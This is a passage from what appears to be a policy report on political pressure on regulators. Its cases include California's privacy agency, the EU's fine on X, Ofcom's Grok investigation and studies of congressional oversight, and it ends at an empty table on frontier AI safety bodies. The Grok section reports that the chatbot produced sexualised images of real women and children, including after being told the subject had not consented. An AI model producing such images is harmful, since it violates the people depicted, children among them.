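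The California Civil Code requires members to stay free of outside influence and to "neither seek nor take instructions from another", wording close to the EU's rule for data protection authorities. But members serve at the pleasure of whoever appointed them, so the governor may dismiss the chair without giving a reason.

In November 2024 the board began the formal process of adopting rules on automated decisions, such as those made by software that screens job or loan applications. The draft also covered advertising based on people's online behaviour, the training of AI systems, and tools that only helped a person to decide. Businesses and a group of state legislators objected. On 4 April 2025 the board told its staff to narrow the draft.

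Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, wrote to the agency on 23 April to warn that the rules could have serious unintended consequences and impose costs that would threaten California's lead in technology. He argued that the agency could do what Proposition 24 required without exceeding its mandate, and he welcomed the board's decision to narrow the draft.

On 1 May the board voted unanimously for a much narrower version of the rules. They would apply only where software replaces, or substantially replaces, a human decision. The new version dropped the provisions on behavioural advertising and the references to artificial intelligence. According to CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, the agency's staff estimated that first-year compliance costs would fall from $834 million to $143 million, and that 90 percent of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply. The board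 adopted the final rules in July.

Board members gave their own reasons, mainly the cost to businesses, the risk of lawsuits and doubts about the extent of the agency's powers. Alastair Mactaggart, who had led the campaign for Proposition 24, voted against the draft in November because he thought it went too far. Newsom had not yet written his letter, so fear of it cannot explain that vote.

Newsom's letter counts as oversight because it dealt with a general rule and named no company. It came after the board had changed direction, so it cannot have started the retreat, though it may have made the retreat harder to stop. The legislators' complaints came before the board changed direction. The agency obtained no change from the companies in return for the narrower rules, so the draft counts as "backed down" and the regulator as unchanged. The agency went on to enforce the privacy law, fining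 the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million that September. Newsom did not need to threaten anyone with dismissal, and the two members he had appointed knew he could dismiss them.

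## 2025 to 2026: The United States presses foreign regulators over American platforms

Unlike Governor Newsom in California, an American vice-president who attacks a regulator in Brussels or London has no direct authority over it. He doesn't choose its leaders, fund it or write its laws, and the people it protects can't vote for or against him. He has to press the regulator's own government with tariffs, trade talks or doubts about military support, and hope that the government cares more about those than about a case against one company. About the only thing he can do directly to foreign officials is bar them from the United States.

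American politicians have no claim over a European regulator under Chief Justice Roberts's argument for presidential control, but they can fairly point out that European rules affect American companies and users who had no vote on them. Governments have long lobbied one another on behalf of their companies, and complaining about a whole law is ordinary diplomacy. The distinction between oversight and interference applies to foreign officials too.

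### The fine against X

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, be open about advertising, and share public data with researchers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties. It opened proceedings against X, Elon Musk's social network, on 18 December 2023, and in July 2024 it told the company its preliminary view that X had broken the law. *How Trump protects Big Tech from Big Brussels* (The Irish Times, 2025) reports that officials then spent more than a year strengthening the case because they were certain X would appeal.

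Meanwhile, American pressure grew. The Centre for European Reform, a think tank, notes that JD Vance, soon to be vice-president, linked American support for NATO to the EU's treatment of X. In May 2025 Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, announced visa restrictions on foreign officials whom his department accused of "censoring Americans". He also reportedly told American diplomats to campaign against the DSA. In late August Trump promised "consequences" for countries whose digital rules he thought harmed American companies. *Trump Squares Off with Brussels Over its Digital Rulebook* (Scott, 2025) points out that he did so only days after the EU and the United States had published the details of a trade agreement.

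The European Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, the first fine under the DSA. The Commission's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) lists three violations. The blue tick deceived users because anyone could buy it, whereas it had once marked accounts whose owners the company had checked. X's public record of its advertisements was not transparent enough, and X had not given researchers access to public data.

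Acting on rumours, Vance had posted the day before that the Commission was about to punish X for refusing to censor, and that the EU should not attack American companies over "garbage". Rubio later called the fine an attack on the American people. None of the three grounds for the fine concerned what people may say on X. Vance's post was interference because he demanded a particular result in an open case, though he did so publicly and the Commission ignored him.

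On 23 December the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States. Four of them ran groups that study or fight online hate and disinformation, including Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate. The fifth was Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the DSA and left office in September 2024. Ifri (2026), a French institute for international relations, lists entry bans, embassy investigations and tariff threats among the means the administration has used against European rules. None of the five had a vote on the fine, but a serving official could easily conclude that their work might one day get them barred too.

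The Commission did not withdraw the fine. X, Musk and the parent company xAI Holdings each appealed to the EU's General Court on 16 February 2026, as Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA* reports. On 15 July the Commission accepted X's plan to correct the three breaches, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). The December decision had given X up to 90 working days to propose remedies, so the July approval roughly fit the procedure's timetable.

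The decision therefore counts as held and the regulator as unchanged. Breton's entry ban doesn't count as "leader removed" because he had already left the Commission. The size of the fine is more open to suspicion. *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026) reports that the Commission based it on the gravity, duration and impact of the breaches. Those criteria leave plenty of room for judgement, so nobody outside the Commission can tell whether fear of Washington lowered the figure.

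### The American argument

American officials object to the DSA partly because of free speech. Big platforms often apply one set of rules worldwide because it is cheaper than running several, so a European rule may limit what Americans can post to each other. The officials' best example is a letter Breton sent to Musk in August 2024, hours before Musk interviewed Trump on X, reminding him of his duties on harmful content. The Commission said Breton had not agreed the letter with his colleagues. But Breton was partly responsible for enforcing the law, and he had warned a platform owner about an interview with an American presidential candidate, so the worry about censorship can't be dismissed.

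The December fine is a poor example of the same problem, because opening up a platform's advertising records and public data makes it easier to see what the platform promotes without requiring anyone to delete a post. The Americans would have a stronger case against the other part of the Commission's 2023 proceedings, which concerns illegal content and disinformation and was still open when the Commission imposed the fine.

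The second complaint is about territory. In September 2026 the American government asked the General Court for permission to join two of the appeals on X's side (US Department of Justice, *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026). Brett Shumate, the official in charge, said the Commission was trying to reach American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction" (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). X plainly operates in Europe, so Shumate's point is stronger when applied to Musk personally and to the parent companies, which the decision also named. EU competition law treats a parent and the subsidiaries it controls as a single business, partly so that a company can't escape a fine by moving its money. The judges will have to decide how far the DSA works the same way.

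The General Court had already rejected attempts by Amazon and Zalando to escape the DSA's strictest duties, according to EU Law Analysis (2025). Most of the largest platforms are American, but the law also burdens Zalando, a German retailer.

Joining a court case is the most defensible thing the United States has done in this dispute, because its argument is on the record, the Commission can answer, and judges decide. But two months earlier the department had also stepped in to defend xAI, Musk's AI company, against a pollution lawsuit in Mississippi, which makes it harder to believe that the department was acting only for American platforms in general. The Commission's spokesman said the Commission was ready to defend the fine, and that nothing in the trade talks would change "because of a DSA case".

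### Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, many people on X used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of real women and children so that they appeared undressed. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites research by Ahmed's group that put the number of sexual images of children at 23,000 or more.

The Commission opened an investigation into Grok in January 2026 and had not decided it by early December. Vergnolle finds that X had filed three annual risk reports, none of which assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". She thinks that if the Commission can't enforce the law here, where the content is clearly illegal, it will hardly manage to do so for disinformation or addictive design. Her worry about American pressure is reasonable, but the delay is weak evidence of that pressure, because the Commission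 took almost two years to reach its first decision against X and the Grok case is less than a year old.

Britain moved faster at first. Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act 2023 and is separate from the government, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January 2026. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For the most serious continuing breaches, it can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site.

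The prospect of a block caused most of the American anger. Three days before the case opened, Florida congresswoman Anna Paulina Luna warned of "consequences" if Prime Minister Keir Starmer went ahead, according to The London Economic. The day after it opened, Sarah Rogers, an undersecretary of state, told GB News that "nothing is off the table" and that Washington would wait to see what Ofcom did, according to Techdirt's *State Department Threatens UK Over Grok Investigation*. The State Department was considering a travel ban on British officials, according to the Washington Examiner's *US issues stark warning to UK over potential ban of Musk's X*. Eastern Eye, citing The Telegraph, reported plans to question Ofcom staff who visited the United States, and possibly to subpoena them, but the report relied on an unnamed source.

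Rogers argued that free societies don't ban platforms like X and that Britain should deal with abusive images through the legal tools it already had. She was open to new tools if governments were cautious, and mentioned the Take It Down Act, an American law against intimate images published without consent, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Blocking a service with 19 million British users because of one feature would be drastic, but Ofcom can't do it alone, since a court must first find the block proportionate. Techdirt also points out in its headline that the United States had passed a law to ban a foreign app, TikTok.

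British ministers pressed in the other direction. In *Secretary of State statement to the House of Commons*, Kendall (2026) announced new criminal offences, which was her job as technology secretary. She also told MPs that the investigation "must not take months and months", that she expected a timeline, and that the government would back Ofcom in using its full powers if X did not act. Unnamed government sources told the BBC that they expected Ofcom to use every power it had. Asking a regulator to hurry only just counts as oversight, but telling it to use every power against one company, in a case it has barely begun, is interference by the test that applies to Vance. Starmer was more careful, telling the Commons that "we're not going to back down" but describing Ofcom's investigation as independent, according to AJ Bell's *X acting to comply with UK law*.

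X gave way quickly on the images, at least by its own account. Ofcom (2026) reported on 15 January that X had introduced measures to stop Grok from making intimate images of people, but it kept the case open. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Reuters found Grok would still produce sexualised images of people, even when the user said the subject had not consented. Digital Policy Alert records that Ofcom concluded on 3 February that it had no jurisdiction over xAI in this case, so it could investigate the platform that carried the images but not the company that made the chatbot.

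In October Ofcom narrowed the case. It had discovered that some accounts whose owners had not proved their age could still see pornography on X. The company fixed this at once, so Ofcom dropped its assessment of X's duties to children without making findings, but kept the right to return to it. It continued the main part of the case, on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) adds that the age-check fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

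The part of the case about children counts as settled on conditions, and the part about illegal images as held so far, with the regulator unchanged. Neither government got quite what it wanted. Nine months after Kendall asked for speed, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding. But it had continued the case after the American threats, and it dropped only a part where X had changed its system. The slow pace also spares Ofcom a confrontation, and a regulator that wanted to avoid one might behave in much the same way.

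### The enforcer that also negotiates

The European Commission both negotiates tariffs and fines American platforms. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, agreed the 2025 trade deal with Trump. Ofcom doesn't negotiate tariffs, so it can't trade its case against X for a lower tariff on British steel.

The Commission has let its political work affect its enforcement work. Zenner and Koomen (2026), in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap*, describe how it delayed decisions against Apple and Meta in 2025 after American tariff threats. It still fined both companies that April under the Digital Markets Act, a companion law on competition. They write that in early 2026 von der Leyen personally directed the delay of a fine against Google that the competition department had already prepared. More than thirty civil society groups called this a capitulation. If the fine never comes and Google changes nothing,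 the Commission will have backed down. A delay alone doesn't count as backing down, but this one is the clearest sign in either jurisdiction that politics affected a case.

The United States was already pressing the EU over technology policy under Joe Biden, before Trump returned to office. After American pressure, the European Commission suspended work on an EU digital levy in July 2021 and dropped European ownership requirements from a planned cloud security scheme in 2024. Both measures were still proposals, so giving them up for a trade advantage was an ordinary political choice. Making the same bargain over whether a company has broken an existing law is harder to defend.

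Zenner and Koomen also suspect that the Commission holds back in advance to avoid weakening its position in foreign policy. That would be anticipatory restraint, which is as hard to prove here as elsewhere. Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026) raises the opposite danger, that the Commission might resist so strongly that it punishes foreign companies unfairly. Open threats can also backfire. According to CEPA's *USTR Bares Its Claws on Euro Tech Rules*, officials in Brussels privately think American attacks hinder the officials' own efforts to cut regulation, because nobody wants to look like they gave in.

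### An independent EU enforcer

Zenner, who runs the office of a German member of the European Parliament, and Koomen, a technology and democracy analyst, want to separate the two jobs. They propose to start in 2027 with a forum where existing regulators coordinate. The EU would then turn an agency that manages health and digital spending programmes into a Digital Enforcement Agency during its next long-term budget, from 2028 to 2034. The new agency would take over enforcement of the DSA, the Digital Markets Act and the rules for the most general AI models, which the Commission's AI Office now enforces. Broader reform of the EU treaties would come later.

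| | Commission today | Proposed agency |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which companies the strictest rules cover | Commission | Still the Commission |
| Investigations and fines | Commission | A chair and five full-time members; the Commission attends without a vote |
| Choosing the decision-makers | Governments nominate commissioners and Parliament approves them | The Commission proposes a chair, Parliament approves and governments appoint |
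| Trade negotiations | Commission | Still the Commission |

Their central argument comes from game theory. If no politician can cancel a fine, a foreign government gains nothing by threatening politicians, so it stops. Ofcom's experience counts against this. British ministers can't cancel its decisions either, yet American officials threatened both the ministers and Ofcom's staff. American officials can still hope to change the law, influence the next appointment or frighten individuals. Separating regulators from politicians probably makes threats less likely to work, which is reason enough to do it, but it won't stop them.

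EU law is the biggest obstacle. Since the *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the EU's highest court has allowed the EU to give agencies only clearly defined executive powers, without broad freedom to make policy. A 2014 ruling on the EU's financial markets authority relaxed this by accepting some discretion within precise limits. Zenner and Koomen think their agency would fit those limits without a treaty change, and Bruegel agrees that it could if its tasks are technical. Zenner and Koomen concede that their design would reduce the constitutional tension without fully resolving it. Checking whether X's advertising records are complete looks technical enough, but deciding whether X did enough about the risks of Grok involves much more judgement, and an agency confined to technical questions might lose that case on appeal.

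The cost seems manageable. The agency would need 450 to 500 staff, about 350 of them from planned Commission teams, and fees on the companies it supervises would cover part of the cost. Zenner and Koomen say the Commission already lacks 76 percent of the staff it needs to supervise the Digital Markets Act. Governments that want a smaller EU budget will still resist.

A more serious objection to a new EU agency is that it would have less political weight than the Commission. The Commission can answer an American tariff with one of its own, while an agency chair facing a visa ban could only ask others for help. Starmer's public support helped Ofcom in January 2026, but a new EU agency could not count on the same from 27 governments with different interests in American trade. Commission officials also argue that keeping policy and enforcement together has benefits, though Zenner and Koomen reply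 that the Commission's own teams have struggled to coordinate on deepfakes.

The proposal would also let the chair serve a second five-year term, with the Commission proposing the candidates. A chair who wanted reappointment would have a reason to please the trade negotiators, just as FCC commissioners have a reason to please a president. This weakness is easier to fix, because a single term, like the Garante's, would avoid it.

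## How often regulators backed down, and which protections held

The European Commission stood by its fine on X but put off its fine on Google, though the pressure came from the same foreign government in both cases. How often regulators gave way across all the disputes depends heavily on what counts as giving way. The table lists the disputes in rough order of date. "Leader removed" includes the loss of a commission member who was not its head.

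| Year | Regulator | Product or firm | Who pressed, and how | Decision | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955–66 | FTC | Pillsbury's mergers | Senators at a hearing, for a tougher line | Overridden by a court | Unchanged |
| 1973–74 | NHTSA | Seat-belt interlock | Congress, by law | Overridden | Powers cut |
| 1977 | FDA | Saccharin | Congress, by law | Overridden | Unchanged |
| 1978–81 | FTC | Advertising to children | Congress, by hearings, funding and law | Overridden in part, then backed down | Powers cut |
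| 2017–20 | TfL | Uber | Prime minister, in interviews | Settled on conditions | Unchanged |
| 2019–20 | FDA | Flavoured e-cigarettes | President, by narrowing his own policy | Backed down in part | Unchanged |
| 2020–21 | FCC | Social media (Section 230) | President, by withdrawing a nomination, for more action | Held | Leader removed |
| 2022–25 | FDA | Juul | Senators, for a ban | Withdrawn for legal and scientific reasons | Unchanged |
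| 2023 | Garante | ChatGPT, emergency order | Deputy prime minister, on Instagram | Settled on conditions | Unchanged |
| 2023 | CMA | Microsoft and Activision | Chancellor, in a public remark | Settled on conditions | Unchanged |
| 2024–26 | Garante | ChatGPT, fine | Nobody | Overridden by a court | Unchanged |
| 2024–25 | FAA | SpaceX | Members of Congress, by hearings and a letter | Licence settled on conditions, fate of fines unknown | Leader removed |
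| 2024–26 | NHTSA | Tesla | White House team, by job cuts | Held so far | Budget or powers cut |
| 2025 | CMA | No single case | Ministers, by replacing the chair | None | Leader removed |
| 2025–26 | FTC | No single case | President, by dismissal | None | Leader removed |
| 2025–26 | Federal Reserve | No single case | President, by attempted dismissal | None | Unchanged |
| 2025 | California's privacy agency | Automated decisions | State legislators, then the governor by letter | Backed down | Unchanged |
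| 2025–26 | European Commission | X | American officials, by threats and entry bans | Held | Unchanged |
| 2026 | Ofcom | X and Grok | American officials, by threats; British ministers, for speed | Settled in part, rest held so far | Unchanged |
| 2026 | European Commission | Google | American government, in a trade dispute | Delayed | Unchanged |

The table omits the 47 technology cases that Public Citizen found were withdrawn or halted in 2025, because the count does not show who pressed for what in any individual case.

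### Three retreats or fourteen losses

By a strict count, which includes only concessions that nobody forced, regulators backed down three times. The FTC dropped its children's advertising plan although Congress had left it one legal ground, the FDA was lenient on flavoured disposables, and California's privacy agency narrowed its draft so that it exempted 90 percent of the businesses it had covered.

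In 14 of the 20 disputes, the regulator weakened, withdrew or delayed its decision, a legislature or court cancelled it, or the regulator lost a leader, powers or staff. This broad count includes these outcomes whatever the reason. Besides the three retreats, it includes four disputes in which Congress or a court cancelled the decision (Pillsbury, the interlock, saccharin and the ChatGPT fine) and four in which the regulator lost a leader (the FCC, the FAA, the CMA and the FTC). In the remaining three, NHTSA lost staff, the FDA withdrew its refusal of Juul and the European Commission put off fining Google.

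Regulators seldom changed course because of criticism alone. When they lost, it was more often because someone could cancel the decision or replace the person responsible. Theresa May, Matteo Salvini and Jeremy Hunt only criticized the regulator, and in all three cases it still got changes from the company. Governor Gavin Newsom only wrote a letter, but he could dismiss two of its five recipients.

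Both totals are uncertain. Excluding the e-cigarette case, where the FDA had no policy of its own to defend, lowers the strict count from three retreats to two. Requiring proof that pressure caused each retreat could lower it to zero, since the FTC's staff had found no workable remedy and California's board had its own doubts. The count rises to five if the Google fine never comes and the FAA turns out to have quietly dropped its fines on SpaceX.

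The 12 American disputes account for all three retreats and for 11 of the 14 losses. Regulators came through six disputes unharmed, five of them European and the other the Federal Reserve's. Europe may protect its regulators better, but American politicians also tend to fight regulators in open hearings, which leave a record.

Politicians pushed for more action in four disputes (Pillsbury, Section 230, Juul and Grok), and none of them has yet got the result they asked for. Politicians who wanted less action did better. Stopping a regulator may be easier than making it act, because a new rule or penalty has to get through staff work, votes and appeals, but four cases are too few to be sure.

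### The cases nobody hears about

These disputes are in the table because they became famous, so three in 20 and 14 in 20 are not estimates of how often regulators in general give way. Most enforcement attracts no political attention, so counting only famous fights overstates how often regulators back down. The count also leaves out cases that regulators never bring, which has the opposite effect.

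Suppose two regulators each find 100 products that break the law. Regulator A expects political trouble over 30 of them and quietly leaves those alone. It acts on the other 70, politicians attack ten of its actions, and it withdraws two. Regulator B acts on all 100, politicians attack 40, and it withdraws eight.

| | Regulator A | Regulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal products found | 100 | 100 |
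| Never pursued, for fear of trouble | 30 | 0 |
| Actions brought | 70 | 100 |
| Actions attacked by politicians | 10 | 40 |
| Actions withdrawn | 2 | 8 |
| Withdrawn, as a share of actions attacked | 20% | 20% |
| Withdrawn, as a share of actions brought | 3% | 8% |
| Withdrawn or never pursued, as a share of products found | 32% | 8% |

Regulator A gave way four times as often as B. Yet a study of only the public fights would make the two look equally firm, and a study of every action brought would make A look firmer. A would also have the better reputation with ministers, because it got into a quarter as many fights.

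Private contacts are just as hard to count from outside. *Legislator Advocacy on Behalf of Constituents and Corporate Donors* (Powell, Judge-Lord and Grimmer, 2021) examines thousands of letters that members of Congress sent to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission over nearly two decades. The letters often mention particular companies that the writers wanted to help or that their voters had complained about, and hardly any of this correspondence reaches the news.

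### Does Congress steer agencies?

Studies with larger samples avoid some of these problems. The classic one is Weingast and Moran's *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983), which the two economists summarised for general readers in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*. Congress rarely holds hearings on what most agencies do, and many scholars took this as a sign that agencies do as they please. Weingast and Moran pointed out that agencies which already do what Congress wants would also attract few hearings, so the number of hearings can't show whether Congress controls them.

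Weingast and Moran instead compared the kinds of cases the FTC brought from 1964 to 1976 with the voting records of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw it. They measured those records using ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group that rates every senator. These ratings alone correctly predicted 82 percent of senators' votes on FTC matters. When the subcommittee was more liberal, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth in Lending Act, a consumer credit law, and a smaller share under the Robinson-Patman Act, an older law that protects small businesses. Weingast and Moran predicted that a sharp fall in the ratings would cause a "drastic reduction" in the share of lending cases, but they gave no figure.

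On this account, the fight over children's advertising arose because the FTC's overseers in Congress changed, not because the agency had stopped obeying them. After the 1976 election, only two of the subcommittee's six members had sat on it before. The subcommittee's average rating fell from 57 to 26 between 1977 and 1979, while the whole Senate's fell only from 46 to 38. Most of the rules that caused the uproar had begun in Congress or at its urging, and as late as 1977 members were complaining that the FTC was too slow.

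The political scientist Terry Moe attacked the argument in 1987. Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of anonymous student notes on his article, lists his main objections. Agencies answer to the White House, several committees and both chambers at once, so a study of one subcommittee leaves out most of the people giving orders. Cutting a budget is also an odd way to punish an agency for doing too little. Moe also thought the statistics were spurious because the FTC's revival had another cause. After a damning report by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, President Nixon appointed two successive chairmen who cleared out the political appointees and hired activists. Congress mostly went along, though some members resented losing the patronage jobs.

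Moe's history seriously weakens the case that Congress controlled the agency, because a liberal subcommittee and Nixon's reforming chairmen overlapped in time, and thirteen years of data from one agency can hardly separate their effects. His doubt that Congress will carry out its threats seems less justified given the laws of 1974, 1977 and 1980.

Feinstein (2017), in *Congress in the Administrative State*, tested the effect of congressional hearings across the whole federal government. He collected 14,431 "infractions" from 1991 to 2012, which were criticisms of an agency by its internal auditors, by GAO or in *New York Times* and *Wall Street Journal* editorials. He sorted them by agency and into 42 topics, then checked whether a committee held a hearing on that agency and topic within a year and whether the same criticism came up again in the following year.

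Complaints that reach a hearing differ from those that don't, so Feinstein paired each of the 5,202 that did with a similar one that did not. Both complaints in a pair concerned the same topic and came from the same two-year Congress, and he matched them as closely as he could on press attention and the political distance between agency and committee. Complaints aired in a hearing came up again 33.3 percent of the time, compared with 40.9 percent for the others. Feinstein reports this difference of about seven and a half percentage points as an 18.5 percent reduction.

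His example is a 2002 hearing at which members of Congress criticised NHTSA for delays after the Firestone tyre scandal. The agency finished the first part of a new defect database nine months later. Members also complained at the hearing about a late rule on tyre-pressure warnings, which NHTSA still had not finished more than two and a half years later.

The figure most relevant to the disputes in the table is the 14.6 percent reduction for politically sensitive complaints, such as those about new rules, soft treatment of industry or the conduct of appointees. That reduction was not statistically significant. An "infraction" is also only something an auditor or editorial writer disliked, which could as easily be wasteful spending as a decision against a firm. The study is decent evidence that hearings improve routine administration, but much weaker evidence that they make regulators drop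 cases.

Feinstein suggests putting each agency under several committees to produce more hearings. But when Clinton, Lewis and Selin surveyed 2,225 American federal executives in 128 agencies in 2007 and 2008 for *Influencing the Bureaucracy*, they found that the more committees oversaw an agency, the less influence its executives said Congress had over policy relative to the White House. Both findings can be true, since several committees may ask more questions and still fail to agree on an instruction. The survey covers only one period, when a Democratic Congress faced a Republican president, and two-thirds of the executives contacted did not respond.

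### Favours for particular firms

A study of merger reviews comes closest to measuring interference in individual cases. Companies in the United States must notify the government of every merger above a certain size, and either the FTC or the Justice Department reviews it. This removes the problem of regulator A, because the regulator can't avoid trouble by never opening the case.

*Political Influence and Merger Antitrust Reviews* (Mehta, Srinivasan and Zhao, 2017) examines mergers between listed American companies from 1998 to 2010. It records whether each company had its headquarters in the state or district of a member of the House or Senate judiciary committees, which oversee both antitrust agencies, and how senior that member was. After companies report a planned merger, the reviewing agency has 30 days to clear it or demand more information. The agency can also end the wait early,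 which is the best outcome for the companies.

Among the mergers most likely to harm competition, an increase of one standard deviation in the seniority of the buyer's committee members was associated with a 12.1 percent higher probability of early clearance and a review 5.8 days shorter, out of roughly 140 days. When the target of a hostile takeover had a senior member on its side, the review took longer and met more obstacles, but reviews were shorter and met fewer obstacles if the target wanted to be bought. So the agencies' decisions tended to match what the local company wanted.

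The tests for causation are fairly good. When a committee seat changed hands for reasons unrelated to the merger, results for local companies changed. Members of equally powerful committees with no say over competition law made no difference. The published version, *The Politics of M&A Antitrust* (2020), reaches the same broad conclusion. However, the study excludes deals that companies abandoned before the review ended, and some of those were probably the ones regulators disliked most.

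The study can't show whether the FTC's formal independence helped. The FTC's members then had protection from removal and the head of the Justice Department had none, but the agencies do not have to disclose which of them reviewed a merger, so nobody could compare the two.

The legal scholar Steel studied the SEC in *Partisan bias in securities enforcement*. The SEC's commissioners come from both parties, but the president's party controls the commission. Career staff can open an investigation themselves, but the commissioners must approve an enforcement action. Steel worked out which party each firm leaned towards, then tracked what happened to the firm when control of the SEC changed.

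He found little or no bias in investigations, which career staff control. In enforcement, which commissioners control, a typical shift towards the party in charge made an action 19 to 23 percent less likely. Industry, geography and changes in policy did not explain the gap. The two findings are hard to compare, because the evidence on investigations comes mostly from the change from Bush to Obama and the evidence on enforcement from the change from Obama to Trump. Obama and Trump may have appointed different sorts of commissioner.

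In environmental law, *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement* also reports better regulatory outcomes for politically connected firms, and it identifies campaign contributions as one way firms become connected. None of these studies involves a public attack on a regulator. The effects are moderate, but they apply to thousands of ordinary decisions, so they may matter more in total than all 20 rows of the table.

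### Do stronger statutes help?

Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, scored the statutes of 106 regulators in 17 countries for formal independence. Actual independence is harder to score. Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, did so for 16 regulators, using signs such as how often people move between politics and the agency and how much politicians influence its budget. He found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. Agencies tended to be more independent in practice if they were older, belonged to European networks, or were in countries where more political actors can veto policy changes.

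Hanretty and Koop found that strong statutes helped modestly, but the effect is no longer statistically significant if the window for counting a new head after a change of government is nine or twelve months instead of six.

A later study found that governments can be more likely to appoint allies to regulators with stronger legal independence. Ennser-Jedenastik (2016), in *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, traced the party ties of about 700 people appointed to run more than 100 regulators in 16 Western European countries between 1996 and 2013. He counted appointees as government allies if they had, for example, held office for a governing party, stood as its candidate or worked for its politicians. Holding other factors constant, the probability that an appointee was a government ally rose from 3 percent at the least independent agencies to between 26 and 28 percent at the most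 independent. He attributes this to ministers taking more care over who runs an agency when they can't give it orders.

Countries with a habit of cronyism might also write stronger statutes to reassure investors, which would produce the same pattern. Ennser-Jedenastik answers that the pattern also appears among agencies within the same country. A party's allies may not always obey it. But his result may explain why studies of turnover and studies of daily practice disagree, because a minister's friend who serves a full term can look independent in turnover figures.

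### Nine protections compared

The disputes tested nine protections, and each of them failed or backfired at least once.

| Protection | Where it held | Where it failed or backfired |
|---|---|---|
| Removal protection | Federal Reserve: Lisa Cook kept her seat | FTC: the president dismissed two members and won in court |
| Fixed terms | Garante: the board outlasted Salvini's criticism | FAA and CMA: the heads left years early |
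| Several members | FCC: the new member arrived too late to matter | FTC: the party balance ended with the dismissals |
| Separate funding | Federal Reserve: it still sets its own budget | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau: it dropped cases anyway |
| Independent panel | CMA: the panel refused Microsoft's arguments in 2023 | CMA: the government proposed abolishing the panel in 2026 |
| Narrow statutory duty | TfL: the court asked only whether Uber was fit and proper | FDA: the law forced it to propose the saccharin ban |
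| Published reasons and data | NHTSA: crash reports supported its Tesla cases | FAA: nobody knows what became of SpaceX's fines |
| Court review | TfL: Uber conceded the safety grounds | Garante: a court annulled the ChatGPT fine |
| Overlapping enforcers | Garante: it could act on ChatGPT without waiting for others | CMA: it was soon alone in blocking Activision |

Removal protection keeps officials in their jobs during a dispute only if judges enforce it quickly. It kept Cook at work during her lawsuit, but not Rebecca Slaughter during most of hers. *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation*, from the free-market American think tank AEI, treats independence as a matter of degree and removal protection as only one part of it. The disputes support this view, since removal protection doesn't help an agency head who resigns under pressure.

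Fixed terms have the same gap. Michael Whitaker at the FAA and Marcus Bokkerink at the CMA each left with years remaining in their terms. The Garante's single terms held up better. What happens after a departure matters too. Hanretty and Koop recount that when the head of Norway's financial regulator left in 1992 after a dispute with the finance ministry, the post stayed empty until parliament had reaffirmed the agency's independence, a more serious consequence than most governments face over a vacancy.

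Having several members on a commission mainly delays political interference. Replacing Michael O'Rielly at the FCC took four months, and by then Donald Trump had lost the election. But Steel's results on the SEC show that having commissioners from two parties doesn't guarantee even-handed treatment. His findings suggest a simpler safeguard: letting career staff open investigations without asking the commissioners.

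Separate funding would have spared the FTC its one-day closure in 1980 and might have saved jobs at NHTSA in 2025. But it does little to protect a regulator if a politician controls the agency's head. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve rather than Congress's annual budget, but this did not save its cases because the president could dismiss its head.

The CMA's panel best protected individual decisions. Parliament can abolish an unpopular panel, but that takes a year or two, long enough for the panel to finish almost any case already under way.

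Statutory duties are harder to judge, because both narrow and broad ones have led to defeats. The Delaney clause was so narrow that it forced the FDA into an unpopular ban, while the FTC's power over "unfair" advertising was so broad that opponents could plausibly call its plan an overreach. TfL's duty to decide whether Uber was "fit and proper" worked better than either. It was narrow enough to keep a prime minister's complaints about jobs out of court, but it also let Uber win back its licence by improving. A duty that sets a standard and lets the firm meet it later gives everyone involved a way to end the dispute.

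Published reasons and data protect a regulator less directly. They make it harder to justify doing nothing, as the Tesla crash reports did, and they let outsiders tell a settlement from a retreat. The Garante published nine demands, so anyone can check which of them OpenAI met. The FAA has published no outcome for SpaceX's fines, so people may suspect its officials of backing down even if they acted honestly. Transparency also depends on politicians, since an administration can relax or abolish a reporting rule.

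Courts protect a decision best when it concerns one firm. In the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), such a decision can come with a hearing, a right to submit evidence and a ban on private contacts with the decision-maker, and judges worry most about fairness in these cases. General rules often have fewer safeguards, which may partly explain why politicians won on seat belts, children's advertising and automated decisions, where the rules covered whole industries. But judges decide the legal question before them and can rule against the regulator, as the Rome court did on the ChatGPT fine.

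When several regulators can act against the same company, a politician has to stop several bodies instead of one. The GDPR's one-stop shop removed that overlap for OpenAI, which also ended the Italian fine. But overlap also makes the strictest regulator easier to criticize. When the CMA was isolated in opposing the Activision deal, that isolation gave its critics a stronger argument than any minister had offered.

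## What this implies for bodies that regulate frontier AI

A frontier AI safety body is a public body that tests, supervises or can restrict the most capable AI models. In late 2026 these bodies have few of the nine protections. The British and American testing centres can't stop a model. The European Commission can, but it also negotiates tariffs with the United States, where most of the developers are based.

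### The bodies in late 2026

| Body | Legal basis | Who controls its head | Money | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
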